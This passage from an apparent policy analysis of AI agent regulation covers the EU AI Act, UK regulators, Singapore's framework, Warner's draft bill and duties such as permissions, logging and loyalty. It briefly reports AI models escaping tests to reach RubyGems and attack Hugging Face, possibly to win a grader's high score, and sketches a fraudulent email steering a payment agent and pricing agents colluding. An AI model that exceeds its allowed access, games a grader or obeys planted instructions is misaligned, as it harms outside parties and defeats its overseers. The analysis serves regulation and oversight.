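The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Anthropic meant to run simulations but mistakenly ran them on the open internet. It is unclear whether such a mistake turns a simulation into a real-world test, and the Act's definition of these tests seems to assume that they are planned. On the other side, Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training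 to cross the threshold for systemic risk, so at least one duty clearly begins before release.

The Commission appears to think that the Act covers incidents during testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, in which models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. This acknowledgment supports the Commission's position on the Act's scope, though it also reflects poorly on its enforcement.

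Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but says the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers the powers themselves limited, because a provider can say it has shut down the model involved and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out what they can require to prevent the next incident, possibly including restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

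The Commission probably has the better case on duties, but the doubters are probably right about remedies. Withdrawing a product protects its buyers, but not a company that the model attacked before anyone had bought it. A power to set conditions on risky tests would suit these incidents better, and Pandit's suggestion comes close to that.

### The same £5,000, sent by a script and by an agent

Suppose the firm adds a rule to its old payment script. If an email from a supplier's address contains new bank details, the script copies them into the supplier file. A fraudster takes over the haulier's mailbox and sends such an email, and that night the script pays £5,000 into the fraudster's account.

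In a second version of the story, the firm uses an agent with the same access to the mailbox, the supplier file and the bank. The agent reads the same email, updates the file and sends the payment, so the firm loses the same £5,000 to the same person. A legislator has to decide whether the law should treat the two programs differently before any loss occurs. Duties could depend on any of three features, and each column below shows what a law would cover if that feature alone triggered them.

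| Case | Interpretation of instructions | Power to act | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that redirects the £5,000 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Agent that redirects the £5,000 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Chatbot that tells the clerk to pay the new account | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Agent that can only book meeting rooms | Caught | Caught | Left out |
| Agent in a test that its developer wrongly believes is sealed off | Caught | Missed, if the law goes by intended access | Missed, if the law goes by the developer's forecast |

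Agents are new because they interpret instructions, but that alone is a poor basis for separate rules. Suppose 100 fraudsters each email a firm requesting £5,000. A script that pays all of them loses £500,000. An agent that finds something odd in 95 of the emails and pays the other five loses £25,000. If legal duties applied only to agents, the firm would have a reason to keep the script, even though it loses twenty times as much.

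Duties about how AI systems interpret instructions can also target the wrong fault. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the view that OpenAI's models obeyed their instructions too zealously. It argues that the most likely explanation is that the models were trying to get a high score from the program grading the test, but acknowledges that the evidence doesn't prove this. If that explanation is right, a duty to clarify ambiguous instructions would not have helped Hugging Face.

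A law based on the power to act would treat the script and the agent alike. Cameron similarly argues, after the Hugging Face incident, for governing the whole system through which a model can act rather than the model. Permissions are also easier to inspect than a model's reasoning. But this trigger misses the chatbot, whose bad advice costs the firm just as much if the clerk follows it, and it covers a vast number of harmless programs. The trigger must also depend on what a system can actually reach. In Anthropic's tests, the intended access was safe but the real access was not, so a developer would have to check the connection as well as describe it.

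The public cares about possible harm, and a rule based on it would sensibly exclude an agent that only books meeting rooms. But somebody has to predict the harm, which again requires the difficult task of listing what an agent might do. The AI Act lists risky uses instead, and paying a company's bills is not among them. A cruder measure, such as the most money a program could send out in a day, would cover an agent that pays invoices without anyone having to predict which payments will go wrong.

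The best arrangement probably uses all three for different purposes. Programs with the power to act would carry basic duties, which would be stricter where the possible harm is greater. The firm would need a payment cap, a log, a way to stop the program and a phone call before any change of bank details, whichever program it used. Advice that can do serious harm, such as the chatbot's, would need separate rules.

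Because the agent interprets instructions, its provider would have a few duties that the script's provider would not. It would have to test the agent with the fraudulent email many times and in many wordings, record what the agent had read before it paid, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed. The script needs only one test email, because if it redirects the payment once, it will do so every time.

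## The obligations that regulators and legislators have set out

Most of the duties that apply to AI agents in late 2026 come from laws that don't mention agents. Britain relies on such laws, and its regulators publish guidance on how they apply. Singapore has written voluntary guidance specifically for agents. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would create a registry of trusted agents and require them to put their users' interests first.

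| Measure | Status | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | Binding | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly compensation for customers |
| The UK competition authority's guidance on agents | Guidance | Nothing for departing from the guidance itself, but the same conduct may break consumer law |
| The UK data protection regulator's code on agents | Planned | Nothing yet, though data protection law already applies |
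| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary guidance | No penalty under the framework, though general law still applies |
| US federal work on agent standards | Voluntary | No penalty, but customers may insist on the standards |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Nothing |

### Britain's existing law

Four British regulators share most of the work on agents: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. They cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), and issued a joint statement through it on 30 October 2026. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* sets out how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together.

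The statement creates no new duties. Coordination matters because one errand can involve several regulators. If a personal agent reads a user's mailbox, finds her a cheaper broadband contract and pays the first bill, data protection law applies to the reading, consumer law to what its supplier told her about the agent, and financial rules possibly to the payment. (The FCA decides case by case whether such an agent's provider needs its authorisation.)

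The most detailed guidance is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is.

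The CMA wants businesses to test an agent before using it, check its work regularly and correct problems quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. One of its examples is an agent that handles refunds and sometimes fails to account for the extra time the shop allows for returns. The CMA suggests refining the agent's prompts and workflows, but a better prompt only makes the right answer more likely. Ordinary code can check a returns deadline, so the shop should put that check in the harness.

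The CMA is less consistent about human review. It asks for a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions, which sounds like approving each one. But in its examples, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers. The examples are the better guide. A shop that handles 3,000 refunds a week could review a sample of 150, but a person who had to approve all 3,000 would soon be approving them without thinking.

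Data protection law also limits what an agent may see. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of a paper the four regulators published in March, compares agents to employees who should have information only when they need it. On that principle, the firm with the overdue invoices should give its agent access to the accounts department's mailbox, not everyone's email. The regulators also want clear thresholds for when software must defer to a person.

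Industry has mostly asked regulators to hold back. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) argued that regulators should not introduce more regulation or guidance prematurely, and should address only specific points of genuine uncertainty. This is a good argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against guidance, which is easy to revise and often the quickest way to remove uncertainty.

### Muse arrives in Britain

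Meta's personal agent, Muse, became the first big test of this approach when it launched in the UK on 24 November. In a letter on 16 November, the regulators had told the Chancellor and other ministers what they expected of firms launching personal agents (DRCF (2026)). *Latest Agentic Score* quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open" (Loosemore (2026)). Consumer law doesn't oblige a company to show a product to the CMA before launch, so the regulators depend on companies to come forward.

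Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before launch. In a statement on launch day, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had since changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, but did not say which terms had changed. The CMA is still in discussions with Meta and will review how Muse works in practice.

The CMA also explained that consumer law requires anyone who supplies a personal agent to tell people about its risks and limitations, both when they sign up and while they use it. Users need to understand what may happen if they give the agent more access to their information or more freedom to act, and must be able to change those settings easily. The terms must match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, if Meta advertised Muse as able to handle someone's travel, a clause that made the user pay for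 every wrong booking would be hard to defend.

This approach got results within weeks, whereas the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027. But the negotiations began only because Meta got in touch, and they were private, so a smaller company can't learn from them which terms to avoid.

The CMA encourages users to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggests that some may want to start slowly. This is sensible advice, but the people in Yan's experiment gained little from setting their own rules. Safe default settings would probably protect more people than advice about changing them.

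Loosemore, who used to work on the government's digital services, says that to his knowledge no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, an issue outside the regulators' main concerns. He argues that the rules for these agents should not simply copy the rules for shopping. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the user can return them, but if it misreports her savings on a benefit claim, she may lose income she depends on or have to repay money months later.

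### Agents that set prices

The CMA also enforces competition law, and is watching businesses that let software set their prices. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) notes that airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing algorithms for decades. The CMA now uses AI agents itself to look for breaches of the law.

According to Bristows, the risk is highest where an agent can recommend or carry out decisions on matters such as prices, discounts or which customers to serve. Businesses should set clear limits, monitor what the agent does and step in quickly if it starts to coordinate with competitors. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) describes how the CMA is scrutinising such software markedly more.

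Suppose two hauliers use pricing agents, and one agent asks the other whether it will also keep the Leeds to London rate at £900. If the other agrees, the hauliers have probably broken the law, because each is responsible for its agent. Suppose instead that the agents never communicate, but each learns from published prices that the other soon matches any cut, so both keep their rates high. Customers pay just as much, but the hauliers may have done nothing illegal, because competition law generally requires some agreement or contact between competitors.

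A fixed program that matches a rival's price within seconds can have the same effect. To close this gap, Parliament would need to change competition law for all pricing software.

### The data protection regulator's enquiries

After agents escaped from their developers' tests in the summer of 2026, the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own AI Security Institute. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarises the ICO's announcement of 8 October. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has not found anyone in breach, and its enquiries continue. It also reported that ten of the largest AI developers had made or promised changes to protect personal data.

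In the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that current methods of training large models make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. This weakens the claim that existing law is enough. The law plainly covers these models, but a regulator that enforced it strictly might have to act against products that millions of people use.

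The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will inform new guidance and a statutory code of practice. A statutory code has more force than ordinary guidance. Courts must take the UK's existing data protection codes into account where relevant, although a company doesn't break the law just by departing from one. The new code could settle questions that the general law leaves open, such as how long an agent may keep information from somebody's mailbox.

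When Muse launched, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that users must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). This is harder with an agent than with an online form, which asks for specific details such as an address and a date of birth. An agent told to "sort out my insurance" may read medical letters that neither the user nor Meta had in mind.

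### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Unlike the CMA's guidance, the framework doesn't interpret a particular law. It recommends good practice to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them, under four headings:

- **Assess and bound the risks in advance.** The organisation chooses suitable tasks, considering what data and systems the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It then restricts the agent's tools and access.
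- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers, and decides at which points a person must approve an action.
- **Use technical controls.** It tests the agent before release, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
- **Help users act responsibly.** It tells them what the agent can do and trains employees who work with it.

The framework starts from what an agent can access and do, much like the inventory of actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend. It therefore suits the invoice agent, which the EU's high-risk rules don't cover. A firm that followed the framework would probably remove the agent's tool for changing bank details or require a person to approve each change.

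A careless firm can ignore the framework, or follow only the parts that cost little, such as a training session. The framework's advice can still become binding through contracts. If a bank in Singapore buys agents only from suppliers that promise to follow the framework, a supplier that skips the recommended testing breaks its contract. The bank can enforce that promise, but a customer harmed by the agent usually can't.

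### The AI AGENT Act

Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the AI AGENT (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer) Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees or lawyers, who must put another person's interests before their own. A discussion draft invites comments before a bill is formally introduced, so it imposes no duties.

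The draft is as much about competition as about safety. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) promises in a one-page summary that startups will be able to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. Users could appoint "trusted custodial agents" for shopping, social media, personal finance and travel. In return, an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

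PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a person who wants an outside agent to buy something on Facebook Marketplace. Some platforms fear that allowing such agents would mean fewer human visitors and less advertising revenue. Amazon has changed its code to keep competing agents out, though its chief executive has said he is open to allowing them.

The registry and the right of access support each other, because a platform that must admit outside agents can fairly ask for some assurance about them. But whoever runs the registry would decide which companies can do business. A startup that waited eight months for registration could run out of money, while a platform's own agent might already have access to everything it needed. The registry would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

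The summary concerns agents for consumers, so the proposal would probably do little for the firm with the overdue invoices.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity. Such standards are voluntary, but they can become binding in practice if government departments or insurers require them. Courts could also use them to judge whether a developer had taken enough care.

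### Eight recurring duties

The same few duties recur in guidance, draft bills and existing laws. Most of them would suit conventional software equally well.

| Duty | Feature it answers | Where it binds | How to check compliance | Main objection | Equally suited to conventional software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded permissions | Power to act | EU and UK data protection law, for access to personal data; share-trading rules, for orders | Attempt a forbidden action and see whether the harness blocks it | A broad tool, such as a web browser, is hard to bound | Yes |
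| Confirmation | Choices made during the run | Payment law, for many online payments | Insert bad requests and count how many people reject | People approve by reflex | No, because a person can approve a fixed rule once |
| Disclosure | Ability to pass for a person | EU AI Act, Article 50; UK consumer law, where it would affect a customer's decision | Pose as a customer | A label doesn't reveal who is responsible | Yes, if the software imitates a person |
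| Records | No faulty line of code to find | EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Pick past transactions and ask the company to reconstruct them | Logs are costly and may expose private data | Yes, but a simpler log will do |
| A means of stopping | Action without supervision | EU share-trading rules; EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Stop the system halfway through a job | It can't recall a completed payment | Yes |
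| Incident reports | Harm that outsiders can't see | EU and UK law, for personal data breaches; EU AI Act, for the most advanced models | Compare reports with logs and complaints | A company can't report what it hasn't noticed | Yes |
| Registration | Unknown owner | EU database of high-risk systems, from December 2027; proposed in the US | Search the register | Criminals won't register | Yes, if the software deals with strangers |
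| Loyalty | Choices made for a user who isn't watching | Human agents and some professions, but no general rule for AI agents | Repeat requests with sellers' payments removed | Sellers' payments fund free services | Yes, if the software ranks or chooses offers |

**Bounded permissions** are the easiest of these duties to justify, because they limit the harm from a mistake whatever its cause. A regulator could ask a company to give a reason for each permission. For example, paying bills is a reason for an agent to have access to the bank account, but not to the personnel files.

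British consumer law already requires **confirmation** for online orders. The seller must make sure that the buyer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button labelled "pay now" or similar. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the buyer. Legislators wrote that rule for people who click the button themselves. If an agent clicks it, perhaps nobody has acknowledged the obligation. The user may have approved the purchase in the agent's app, as OpenAI requires, but the seller can't see that approval. A short amendment could let the seller rely on a confirmation that the agent passes on.

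Customers may want to know whether they are talking to software, and **disclosure** rules differ on when they must be told. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) requires a label only where the fact might affect people's decisions. The CMA's condition spares customers some pointless labels, but the EU rule is simpler to follow because businesses don't have to guess what their customers care about.

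Businesses also want to know when a visitor is an agent, and whose agent it is. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots. For 97.7% of the agent visits that Arkose judged legitimate, the website had no verified information about which agent was visiting or who had sent it. Arkose benefits if the problem looks large, and an agent may disclose nothing simply because its developer has no agreed way to identify it. PYMNTS describes growing calls for "know your agent" standards modelled on the checks that banks make on new customers.

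**Records** are inadequate, if another Arkose figure is right. In a February survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. For the invoice script, the firm needs to keep the inputs and the code version. For the agent, it also needs to keep the emails the agent had read, its tool calls and the model version. That log soon amounts to a second copy of the mailbox and would be useful to a fraudster, so the firm should restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period.

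**A means of stopping** an agent has to leave whatever it was working on in a safe state. Suppose the clerk stops the invoice agent after it has changed the haulier's bank details but before it pays the £5,000. The supplier file now contains the fraudster's account, so the next payment will go there even if a person makes it. A tester should stop the agent at several points in a job and check what it leaves behind.

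**Incident reports** are compulsory in the EU and UK after most personal data breaches, whatever type of software is involved, and are normally due within 72 hours of the organisation becoming aware of the breach. This duty probably wouldn't cover the haulier's £5,000 loss if the haulier is a company, because the firm has lost money rather than personal data. A wider duty would need a threshold, such as any loss above £10,000 or any action outside the agent's written limits. The second threshold would also cover mistakes that did no harm, which are often the most useful to learn from.

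Registration would show who is behind an agent, which is a familiar problem in agent networks, but it would provide little information about the agent's quality. If the government calls its list a registry of "trusted" agents, many consumers will take a listing as a recommendation, so the government should either test the agents or choose a more modest name.

### Loyalty from a shopping agent that sellers pay

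**Loyalty** is the least settled of the eight duties. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that companies may steer agents to favour their own interests over their users'. It finds no current requirement to disclose these conflicts of interest, and recommends a duty of loyalty for companies whose agents serve consumers, particularly in finance and healthcare.

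Under guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business whose AI agent finds customers the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that the CMA is also concerned that companies might design agents to nudge consumers towards choices that benefit the company, or that agents might learn to do so.

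A duty to disclose and a duty of loyalty can lead an agent to make different purchases. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a particular dishwasher for no more than £450. One shop sells it for £380 and pays the agent's company nothing. Another sells it for £400 and pays the company a £40 commission. Both shops offer the same delivery and guarantee.

| Rule | What the agent buys | What the user pays |
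|---|---|---|
| No rule | The £400 machine, without mentioning the commission | £400 |
| Disclosure only | The £400 machine, with a note about the commission | £400 |
| The commission may not influence the choice | The £380 machine | £380 |
| The company must pass the commission on to the user | The £400 machine | £360 after the refund |

A note in an app disclosing a commission does little for a user who bought an agent so that she wouldn't have to read such things. The traditional law of agency is stricter, because a human agent may not keep a commission from the other side without the principal's informed consent. Passing the commission on to the user would leave her best off, but a company that gives up its commissions has to charge a subscription, and people who can't afford one may lose the service. A rule that the commission may not influence the agent's choice seems the best compromise,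 since the company could still earn money when the shop paying the commission is cheapest.

British courts might not impose even that rule without legislation. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from the lenders owed those customers no duty of loyalty. The dealers were selling cars for their own profit and had not undertaken to put the customers first. A shop's own assistant is in much the same position. A company that advertises a personal agent as working for its user would find it harder to argue that it owed the user no such duty.

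A regulator could test for loyalty by giving the agent the same 500 shopping requests twice, once with commissions visible and once with them removed. Because the agent's choices vary from run to run, the regulator would also need to repeat the test to see how much of any difference is chance. A company could pass more easily by giving the model no access to commission data. The test would miss an agent that never searches shops that pay no commission, so the CMA's demand for information about market coverage is useful.

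Price-comparison websites have had this conflict of interest for years, with or without AI. A shopper who uses one can usually scroll down and find the £380 dishwasher, but an agent may buy the £400 one without showing her a list.
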